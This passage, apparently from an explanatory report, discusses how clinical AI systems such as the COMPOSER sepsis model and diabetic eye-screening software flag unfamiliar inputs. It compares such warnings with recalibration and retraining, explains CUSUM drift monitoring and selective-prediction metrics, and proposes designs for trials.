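A trial of the check would need to give both groups the same model, threshold and alert. In one group, the system would give no alert when an hour of patient data looked unfamiliar. In the other, it would score that hour as usual. Any difference in outcomes would then come from the check. A third group could see the word "indeterminate" with a suggested action, such as repeating a blood test, which would show whether a visible warning is better than no alert.

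Randomising individual patients would miss part of the effect. If the check works by preventing alert fatigue, its benefit depends on how many alerts a nurse sees in total, and the same nurse would care for patients from both groups. A better trial would randomise whole departments, or switch the check on and off in the same department for months at a time.

A trial that measured deaths would need many patients and take years. If the check caused the entire fall in deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, a trial randomising individual patients would need about 4,100 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the rate UCSD's two departments saw such patients, that would take almost three years. If the check caused half of the fall, it would take more than ten. Randomising departments instead of individuals would require still more patients.

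Researchers could learn much more quickly by running both versions on the same patients with the alerts hidden from staff. That would show how many false alarms the check prevents and for how many patients with sepsis it delays a warning. If the alerts rarely differ between versions, the check can't have much effect on deaths, and a large trial would be a waste. If they often differ, a trial could measure how quickly nurses respond, how soon patients with sepsis get antibiotics, and how many patients without sepsis get them unnecessarily.

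### Later work on COMPOSER

The most important later development deals with uncertain scores rather than unfamiliar inputs. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, kept the original check and added a second step for patients with risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75. A language model searches these patients' clinical notes for signs of severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. A formula then ranks the 19 conditions by likelihood. The system alerts only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

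The team ran this version silently on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. Both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, but 58.2% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% of the original's. When the model is unsure, looking for more information may therefore work better than showing a doubtful prediction or withholding it.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, though. The team counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis was among the five most likely conditions, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient without sepsis, an alert could reach a nurse in real use but not count as a false alarm in the study. Staff never saw the alerts, so the study could not test whether they improved patient outcomes.

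Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) used COMPOSER's scores to sort 34,087 emergency patients at two health systems by their probability of sepsis (*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*). At UCSD, patients with probable sepsis were less likely to die if they got antibiotics within an hour of arrival. Among patients with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, early antibiotics made no clear difference. The study was observational and didn't test the OOD check, but its results fit the idea that a correct early alert can save lives while an alert about a doubtful case may achieve little.

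UCSD has also completed a randomised trial of AI in sepsis care at its emergency departments. UC San Diego Health's *Study: Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to assess the care that patients with severe sepsis have received. The trial didn't test COMPOSER's check either, but it suggests that a randomised trial of the check would be feasible there.

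A review of the field, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), concludes that a model can predict sepsis well without helping patients. It finds that studies are inconsistent in how they handle basic questions, such as who should get the alert and when they should call for help. COMPOSER's developers answered those questions for high scores but not for indeterminate ones.

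### Photographs that eye-screening software refuses

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so health services screen people with diabetes by photographing their retinas. Some AI programs that read these photographs first check whether the image is good enough, and call it "ungradable" if it isn't. This works as a narrow kind of OOD check because developers usually train such programs on clear photographs, and a dark or blurred one differs from those. But like VUNO's filter for retinal photographs, a quality check can miss a disease that the program has no label for.

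For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using Google's program at 11 clinics in Thailand. Previously, nurses had sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for the result. The program could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Nurses were especially frustrated when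 they saw no disease in a rejected image and thought the second appointment was unnecessary.

The researchers changed the procedure during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review refused images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The software still refused the same images, but a refusal no longer led automatically to a referral.

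In a later Thai study, *real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable images and poor vision, so it doesn't show how many came from the quality check.

#### Software and human graders disagree

Google's program, now called ARDA, has screened more than 200,000 people, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. It still rejects many photographs that people can read. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) examined 4,537 images from 45 sites. ARDA classified 947 of them as ungradable for diabetic eye disease, while human graders classified only 596 that way. At least 351 of the 947 (37%) were therefore images that the human graders could read. Among all the images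 that people could grade, 83% showed no diabetic eye disease. If the 351 were similar, about 290 of those patients had no diabetic eye disease and no medical need for a second appointment.

Refusal rates vary widely between programs and clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of AI screening in practice, found rates from 3% to 24% in several studies. In another, the software refused 36% of images and an ophthalmologist only 16%. Common causes include cataracts, which cloud the lens, and small pupils. Because these problems are in the patient's eye, taking another photograph may not help.

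A check can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders at an Indian health centre found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts. The software rejected only four eyes, none of them among those 21, so it gave results for at least 46 eyes that the graders considered ungradable. A patient with a cataract could receive a result of "no disease" because the photograph didn't show the retina clearly. The software may have falsely reassured some patients this way, which could be worse than the delays caused by the strict check in Thailand because nobody would arrange a second look.

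#### What happens after a refusal

Refusing an image protects the patient only if somebody then examines the eye. In a pilot study in northern India, *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025), patients with ungradable images were advised to visit the district hospital, and the researchers telephoned a month later to ask whether they had gone. This kind of follow-up is uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) found that AI screening made patients more likely to attend their next appointment, but the studies it reviewed lacked data on ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many of those patients dropped out.

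The same review cites earlier work in which nearly 31 studies of AI eye screening left ungradable images out of their results. This makes a program look better than it is. Suppose a program gives no result for 20 of 100 patients and is right about 76 of the other 80. Its reported accuracy is 95%, but only 76 of the 100 patients got a correct answer. A stricter check could raise the reported accuracy further while helping fewer people.

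### Monitoring with control charts

COMPOSER's team also monitors drift in a simple way. A dashboard compares the median of each input, such as heart rate, with limits based on the training data. Every two weeks, the team checks how many sepsis cases the model detects and how many of its alerts are correct. If performance falls too far, the team must retrain the model under a plan agreed in advance. As of the 2024 report, they hadn't needed to.

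Researchers at the FDA have adapted statistical process control, a more sensitive method from manufacturing. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to extract features from each image and measure how similar those features are to the average for the training images. Their first rule flags any image whose similarity is more than three standard deviations from the training mean. Their second, CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), adds up small deviations from day to day.

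To detect a fall in similarity, CUSUM updates a running total each day:

Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ + k)

Here xᵢ is the day's average similarity, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The total starts at 0, and the system raises an alarm when the total falls below −h, where h is commonly four standard deviations.

Suppose a new scanner lowers the daily average by 1.5 standard deviations. The three-standard-deviation rule would usually not give an alarm, because no single day is extreme enough. CUSUM adds up each day's drop minus the allowance of 0.5, so its total falls by one standard deviation a day and it gives an alarm on the fifth day. A smaller allowance (k) or alarm threshold (h) would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

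Zamzmi and colleagues tested both rules in simulations of a clinic that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. In the first month, no more than 1% of the images were of the wrong kind. In the second month, the share rose slightly:

| Wrong images added | Share in second month | When CUSUM detected the change |
|---|---|---|
| CT slices from a different angle | 3–5% | After two days |
| Other scans mixed with chest X-rays | 2–4% | On the first day |
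| Children's chest X-rays mixed with adults' | 3–5% | Within a day, but with earlier false alarms |

The three-standard-deviation rule did much worse on daily averages. For the CT slices, it gave an alarm on day 34, but most later days stayed just inside its limits. A few strange images barely change an average of 100 images, and the rule doesn't carry results over from one day to the next.

Judging individual images was harder when the difference was subtle. The system flagged 98.4% of images that weren't chest X-rays, but only 85.4% of children's chest X-rays, and it wrongly flagged 14.9% of adults' chest X-rays. In a clinic where 4 of 100 daily X-rays came from children, it would correctly flag about three of those and wrongly flag about 14 from adults, so only about one warning in five would be right. The scores can therefore be too unreliable for warnings about single patients but still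 help detect a change in the clinic's patients.

The 14.9% is also far higher than expected. A limit of three standard deviations would flag only about 0.3% of new adult X-rays if the scores followed a bell curve and the X-rays resembled the training images.

A CUSUM alarm shows that something has changed but not what. The children's and adults' X-rays came from different collections, so the system may have reacted partly to the equipment or the way staff took the images. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against concluding that the patients' ages caused the alarm.

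### What regulators ask for

Zamzmi and colleagues' paper is research, and manufacturers don't have to follow it. In January 2025, the FDA published draft recommendations for AI-enabled device software that address similar issues more generally. The agency asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, show that the data represent the patients the device is meant for, and explain any plans for monitoring performance after release. Those plans could include control charts.

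A manufacturer can often sell a device in the United States without showing that it improves patients' health. Bayesian Health's sepsis product, described in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* (2026), went through 510(k), a process in which the FDA decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. When Shashikumar and colleagues described COMPOSER in 2021, no machine-learning sepsis product was on the market to serve as a comparison. Now that one is, later products may be easier to clear, whether or not they can recognise unfamiliar patients.

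The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broader duties for high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output when necessary. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

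Neither article mentions OOD detection. A warning about an unfamiliar scan would be one way to help a radiologist notice the system's limits, but a manufacturer might argue that clear instructions and staff training are enough. Instructions would not cover every case, though, because an input can fit the stated intended use and still be unfamiliar to the system.

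## How does a warning differ from making the model more accurate?

A warning does not change the model's predictions, so it can help only by influencing the person who reads it. Retraining the model, adding data, recalibrating its scores or adapting it to a new scanner does change the predictions.

In the Swiss mammography study, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. If the hospitals had put a warning on every Philips image, the program would still have missed the same 12, and any benefit would have come from radiologists reading those images more carefully. Lowering the threshold for that machine from 23 to 16 made the program flag 4 of the 12.

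The model is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x). A warning adds a second output, w(x), which is 1 if the input looks unfamiliar and 0 if it doesn't. The clinician decides using x, f(x) and w(x). Improving accuracy means replacing f with a different function. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of reliability scores for image classifiers, freezes the classifier after training, so the scores can't alter its predictions. Withholding a prediction also leaves f unchanged and only hides some of its output.

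A developer who isn't sure whether a change affects the model's accuracy or only warns clinicians can run the old and new systems on stored cases with no clinician involved. If both systems make the same predictions, the change can only affect care by influencing what clinicians do with the output.

### Ways to make the model more accurate

**Recalibration** changes how the system converts the model's scores into probabilities or labels, usually without changing their order. Google's mammography model needed this in its London test. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, and the model's recall rate fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at the first screening service and from 12.3% to 10% at the second. The mix of women changed from week to week, which may explain part of the fall. But the human readers' recall rate at the first service rose from 3.8% to 4.7% over the same period,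 so the new threshold probably caused most of the fall there. Raising the threshold can also make the model miss more cancers, and the trial included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to measure this effect well.

Recalibration can also correct the probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, on local patients:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, studied a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its probabilities were squeezed towards the middle, and the slope b needed to correct them was between 2.8 and 3.5. With b = 3 and a = 0, a predicted risk of 70% becomes 93%, and 30% becomes 7%.

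**Retraining** on local patients can also change the order. Pardo and colleagues' model came from a Boston hospital. It had an AUROC of 0.489, no better than chance, when used unchanged on patients in Amsterdam. Further training on Amsterdam data raised the AUROC to 0.974. A new model trained only on Amsterdam data typically reached 0.963, so most of the gain came from the local data. The Boston model was more useful where deaths were rarer, because training from scratch sometimes failed there.

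The jump in AUROC from 0.489 to 0.974 makes retraining look better than it would be in daily use. The team scored the model on the last 48 hours of each stay, when dying patients are easiest to tell from those about to leave. On data from three days earlier, the retrained model's AUROC was 0.772. The unchanged model also used Boston's scaling for each measurement, while the retrained one used Amsterdam's, so some of the improvement may have come just from rescaling the inputs.

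Even a small amount of local data can help. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (2026) describes a score that did worse than guessing on a new group of people, with an AUROC of 0.398. Fine-tuning with 10% of the local data helped substantially, and using 70% raised the AUROC to 0.671, which is still modest.

Some vendors build local tuning into the product, as Epic did with the second version of its sepsis model. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the second at the same four health systems. Epic also replaced the logistic regression with a set of decision trees, so the improvement can't be attributed to tuning alone.

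**Adding data from other hospitals** is meant to prepare a model for places it hasn't seen. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) tested this with three Dutch hospitals. At the third hospital, the models trained at each of the other two had AUROCs 6.0 and 6.8 percentage points lower than a model trained on the third hospital's own patients. A model trained on data from both was 5.4 points lower. These differences varied by about 2 points between test runs, so the advantage of combining the data could be due to chance.

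**Domain adaptation** adjusts a model to work on data from a new source, such as another scanner, often without new labels. The methods differ in what data they need, as *DG-TTA* (2025) explains. Ordinary fine-tuning requires someone to label new images. Unsupervised adaptation doesn't, but it usually needs the original training images as well as the new ones, and a hospital using a commercial product is unlikely to have the originals. "Source-free" methods need only the existing model and images from the new source.

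### The ceiling on what a warning can do

If a warning works perfectly, the clinician ignores a wrong prediction and decides as well as they would have without AI, whereas a correct prediction can help them decide better than that.

The randomised survey mentioned earlier, in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased models, measured the effects of both good and bad predictions. Sarah Jabbour led the study, which the medical journal *JAMA* published in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the team had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians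 also saw heatmaps of the areas each model had relied on.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results as percentages of correct diagnoses:

| What clinicians saw | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without heatmaps, a perfect warning about the biased model could have brought clinicians' accuracy back up from 61.7% to 73.0%, a gain of 11.3 percentage points. Replacing the biased model with the standard one would have gained 14.2 points. In this case, then, a warning could in theory recover about four-fifths of the benefit of a better model. A biased prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a standard prediction raised it.

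The standard model was sometimes wrong, so its 2.9-point benefit is smaller than the benefit a correct prediction can provide. In the later study of withheld predictions, clinicians gained about 6 points from seeing predictions that were mostly right. Specialists can benefit too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain MRI scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. But they always worked without AI first, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

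A warning can improve a decision beyond what the original information allows if it leads to new information. When a nurse retakes a blurred photograph, the model stays the same but gets an input it can handle. A second reader or a biopsy can also give the clinician information that neither they nor the model had before.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) tested a similar approach, in which the system combined the radiologist's decision with the AI's in uncertain cases. The AUROC was 0.884, compared with 0.830 for radiologists alone. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. If the system flagged a mammogram whenever either the radiologist or the AI did, combining their decisions could not have raised specificity by itself, so some of the improvement probably came from the help radiologists got on other cases.

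### An example with 1,000 decisions

Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions with the help of a model, and in 100 of them the input is unfamiliar and the prediction is wrong. (In practice, some predictions on unfamiliar inputs would be right.) The hospital can add a warning or improve the model.

Two of the figures come from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, the first version of the study of withheld predictions: 56% correct with an unreliable prediction in view and 64% with it withheld. Using 64% for a warning is optimistic, because a clinician who can still see the wrong prediction may follow it. The other figures are assumptions:

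- The detector catches 80 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs.
- It gives false warnings on 45 of the 900 familiar ones, or 5%.
- Each false warning makes the clinician 5 percentage points less likely to be right, because they lose the benefit of a good prediction.
- Retraining corrects 50 of the 100 wrong predictions, and clinicians are then right 78% of the time on those 50.

The 80 correct warnings add 80 × (0.64 − 0.56), or 6.4 correct decisions. The false warnings remove 45 × 0.05, or 2.25, so the net gain is 4.15. Retraining adds 50 × (0.78 − 0.56), or 11.

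The better model wins here even though it corrects fewer cases than the detector catches. Each corrected prediction is worth 22 percentage points and each correct warning only 8. In general, the gains are

warning = c(w − m) − f·b

better model = k(r − m)

where c is the number of wrong predictions the detector catches, f the number of false warnings and k the number of predictions that retraining corrects. The clinician's accuracy is m when misled, w when warned and r when the prediction is right, and b is the accuracy lost to each false warning.

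The 78% assumption favours the better model. Clinicians without AI were right about 66% of the time on these hard cases. If a correct prediction adds only 5 points, as the example assumes for familiar cases, they would reach about 71% rather than 78%. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result. Each row changes only what it mentions.

| Change to the assumptions | Gain from warning | Gain from better model |
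|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 11.0 |
| Clinicians are right 71% of the time on corrected predictions | 4.15 | 7.5 |
| The detector catches only 40 of the 100 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Clinicians ignore half of all warnings | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| Retraining corrects only 10 predictions | 4.15 | 2.2 |
| Retraining corrects 50 predictions but spoils 35 others | 4.15 | 3.3 |
| A second reader raises accuracy to 75% on the 80 caught cases | 12.95 | 11.0 |
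| Only 20 of the 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar | −1.2 | 2.2 |

(The sixth row assumes that spoiling a prediction costs as much as correcting one gains. The last keeps the same rates, so the detector catches 16 inputs and gives 49 false warnings, and retraining corrects 10 predictions.)

A warning helps more than retraining when retraining can't fix much, such as when a new disease arrives and nobody has labelled images of it yet. A detector could in principle flag the first patient, although detectors often miss unlisted diseases. A warning also helps more if retraining damages too many predictions that used to be right. In this example, the retrained model would lose its advantage if retraining made about 31 of the 900 predictions on familiar cases wrong.

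A second reader makes the largest difference to the value of a warning. The warning overtakes the better model if accuracy on the cases it catches reaches only about 73%. But the hospital would need staff for 125 extra readings, 45 of them for ordinary inputs.

With these error rates, the same warning does more harm than good if fewer than 38 of the 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar. A less sensitive threshold would reduce the harm but also catch fewer of the unfamiliar inputs.

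The benefit may also depend on who reads the warning. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, physicians were right 59% of the time when shown unreliable predictions and 63% when those predictions were withheld. For nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the figures were 51% and 66%. With these figures, the warning in the example would add about 1 correct decision per 1,000 among physicians and nearly 10 among the other clinicians. The study was too small to show that the two groups differ, but the gap is a reason to test them separately.

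#### Using both

The gain from using a warning and a better model together isn't the sum of their separate gains. Suppose the hospital retrains the model but keeps the old detector, which still flags 40 of the 50 inputs that the model now gets right. If clinicians who see those warnings are right 64% of the time instead of 78%, the warnings lead to 5.6 fewer correct decisions. The detector also flags 40 of the 50 remaining errors, which adds 3.2 correct decisions, while its false warnings on familiar inputs still lose 2.25. The total gain is 11 + 3.2 − 5.6 − 2.25 = 6.35 correct decisions, compared with 11 from the better model alone.

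If the developers also update the detector to stop flagging those 50 inputs, the total rises to 11.95. Developers therefore need to update the detector whenever they update the model, even if the new model is better in every way.

### Why withholding makes a model look more accurate

A system's reported accuracy can rise just because it withholds its least reliable predictions, as with the eye-screening studies that left out ungradable images. Readers also need to know the coverage, the share of cases that received a prediction, to tell whether a reported improvement comes from the model or from withholding.

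Suppose each prediction has a score s, where a higher score means it is more likely to be wrong, and the system shows predictions with s at or below a threshold τ. *ShiftGuard* defines coverage C and selective risk R as

C(τ) = predictions shown / all cases

R(τ) = wrong predictions shown / predictions shown

Plotting R against C for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, the curve behind the AURC measure described earlier. Here are three points on such a curve for an imaginary model that is wrong about 30 of 200 patients:

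| Coverage | Predictions shown | Wrong predictions shown | Reported accuracy | Patients with a right prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 30 | 85.0% | 170 |
| 70% | 140 | 10 | 92.9% | 130 |
| 40% | 80 | 2 | 97.5% | 78 |

As the system withholds more predictions, its reported accuracy rises from 85% to 97.5%, but the number of patients who get a correct prediction falls from 170 to 78. A better model that withholds nothing and is correct for 92% of all 200 patients gives 184 of them a correct prediction. At 70% coverage, the old model has a slightly higher reported accuracy, 92.9%, but gives only 130 patients a correct prediction.

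The shape of the curve shows how well the score finds errors. If the system withheld predictions at random, the risk would stay at about 15% whatever the coverage. If it withheld exactly the 30 wrong predictions, the risk would reach zero at 85% coverage. But a better score can't lower the risk at 100% coverage. That risk is the model's error rate, which falls only if the model becomes more accurate.

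Withholding predictions can still be worthwhile. At 70% coverage, it removed 20 of the 30 wrong predictions, and a clinician still assesses the 60 patients whose predictions were withheld. The reported accuracy doesn't measure how well the clinician does on those patients, so a hospital also needs the accuracy of the final decisions for all 200 patients.

Researchers have several ways to keep coverage in view:

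- *MoBayes* (2026), a study of conversational decision support, compares systems at the same coverage.
- *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also reports "generalized risk", the share of all images that are both accepted and misclassified. In the example above, this falls from 15% to 5% and then 1%.
- *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a measure that multiplies accuracy by coverage, so that a system gets less credit for being right about a few easy cases.

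A low generalized risk can also be misleading, because a system that withholds every prediction gets a perfect 0%. Selective risk is undefined in that case because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, and *ShiftGuard* rightly does not count it as 0%.

A single number for the whole curve can be hard to compare between studies. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area under its curve by the range of coverage it tested, which makes the values slightly larger. It also warns that combining the predictions from five versions of a model into one curve can give a quite different area from averaging five separate curves.

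### Turning warnings into training data

Warnings can help developers improve a model by showing them which cases to label. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the detector flags 125 inputs, and 80 of them are unfamiliar. If a radiologist labelled 125 inputs chosen at random, about 12 or 13 would be unfamiliar. Even the weaker detector, which catches 40 unfamiliar inputs and gives 45 false warnings, would yield far more unfamiliar inputs per label than random choice.

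However, the flagged inputs are a biased sample. They exclude the 20 unfamiliar inputs that the detector missed, which may be the ones that look most like ordinary cases. Training only on flagged inputs could also make the model worse for other patients. Adding a few randomly chosen cases would help with both problems.

Developers can also use drift monitoring to decide when to retrain a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitoring system checked the model's inputs and didn't need the patients' outcomes. It detected changes in patients' demographics, where they had been admitted from and important laboratory tests. Updating the model whenever the system detected drift significantly improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

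In that study, drift detection improved the predictions only because somebody retrained the model in response. The study doesn't show that warnings to individual clinicians would have helped.

### When a better model makes a worse detector

Making a model more robust can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. A robust model gives the same answer when an irrelevant detail, such as the scanner, changes, but detecting a new scanner depends on that detail.

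Some forms of domain adaptation deliberately remove information about where an image came from. *DigitAb* (2026), a method for identifying cell types in microscope images, trains its main network against two others, called discriminators, which learn to predict which collection an image came from. The main network learns to identify cells while also making the discriminators' predictions less accurate, and a setting called λ controls how much weight this second goal gets. The discriminators then train again with the correct answers, and the cycle repeats. If the training succeeds, images from different laboratories end up with similar features.

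*Adaptive multi-stage domain unlearning for white-matter lesion segmentation* (Preložnik and Špiclin, 2026) applies the same idea to brain MRI scans. The method goes through several deep layers of the network in turn and reduces the information in each about which scanner took the image.

A Mahalanobis detector would probably become worse at recognising a new scanner if it used features trained to remove signs of where an image came from. This does no harm if the model now reads the new scanner's images correctly, and it prevents needless warnings. But removing those signs doesn't guarantee that the predictions are right. If the model still makes mistakes on the new scanner's images, clinicians could get the same wrong predictions as before with fewer warnings.

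Detectors that use the model's output have a similar problem. Developers often train a model on brightened or shifted copies of each image so that these changes don't affect its predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that using the predictions to detect such changes is "directly at odds" with this aim.

But robustness isn't always the right goal. Anthony and colleagues describe a range from harmless changes to artefacts that make the task impossible. A model should be trained to handle a slightly grainy scan, but if a metal implant hides the organ being examined, a warning is better than a confident prediction. Developers have to specify which changes the model should handle and which the detector should flag.

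Developers can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the detector separate from the clinical model. The detector could read the manufacturer's name from the image header, or use features from another network, as the detector for eye surgery did. Developers can also measure how much information about the source remains in the clinical model's features. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), a review, recommends reporting how well a model's features reveal both the disease and the hospital or scanner. It also cites a study of voice recordings in which removing information about the medical centre lowered accuracy on familiar data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) proposes a measure of the trade-off between robustness and detection.

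### A trial with four groups

A hospital with a limited budget needs to know whether to spend it on warnings, a better model or both. A trial could answer this by randomly assigning clinicians to four groups:

| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | Neither | Better model only |
| **Warning** | Warning only | Both |

All four groups would judge the same patients. The predictions and warnings should come from real software, mistakes included, because if the warnings were always right, the study couldn't measure the harm false ones do. The "both" group needs a detector updated for the improved model. Clinicians shouldn't know which version of the model they have, since people may trust a product more if they hear it is new.

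The cases should include familiar images, images from a new scanner and images of a disease that neither model has a label for. Retraining may help with the new scanner, while the unlisted disease tests what a warning can do when neither model can give the right label. Each clinician should also judge some cases without AI, to show the ceiling for each group. These unaided cases should be spread through the survey, not all placed at the start as in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

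The trial should allow clinicians to respond to a warning as they would at work. If they can only choose a diagnosis, a warning can do little more than return them to their unaided accuracy. If they can also request a repeat scan or a second opinion, the trial can measure whether warnings raise accuracy above that level and how much extra work they create. It should count missed and unneeded treatments separately, because withholding predictions affected the two differently.

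Comparing the groups would also show whether the warning still helps once the model is better. The researchers would take the warning's effect with the improved model and subtract its effect with the original:

(both − better model only) − (warning only − neither)

In the example with 1,000 decisions, the warning increases the number of correct decisions by 4.15 with the original model. With the improved model, it increases the number by only 0.95 if the developers have updated the detector, and reduces it by 4.65 if they haven't.

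Effects this small are hard to detect in an ordinary mix of cases. If clinicians are right about 80% of the time overall, a trial would need roughly 146,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.15 correct decisions per 1,000. On the unfamiliar cases alone, the warning raises accuracy from 56% to 62.4%, and about 920 decisions per group would be enough. Detecting whether the warning's effect differs by that much between the two models would take about twice as many per group. All these sample sizes would need to be somewhat larger because decisions by the same clinician, or about the same patient, tend to be alike.

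The researchers could therefore include many more unfamiliar cases than a hospital would see, then weight the results to match a realistic mix. They would still need enough familiar cases to measure the harm from false warnings, because that small harm would affect far more patients in a real hospital. With so many unfamiliar cases, the warnings would also be right more often than in a hospital, so clinicians might take them more seriously. To check for this, the researchers could give some clinicians a realistic mix and see whether they ignore more of the warnings.
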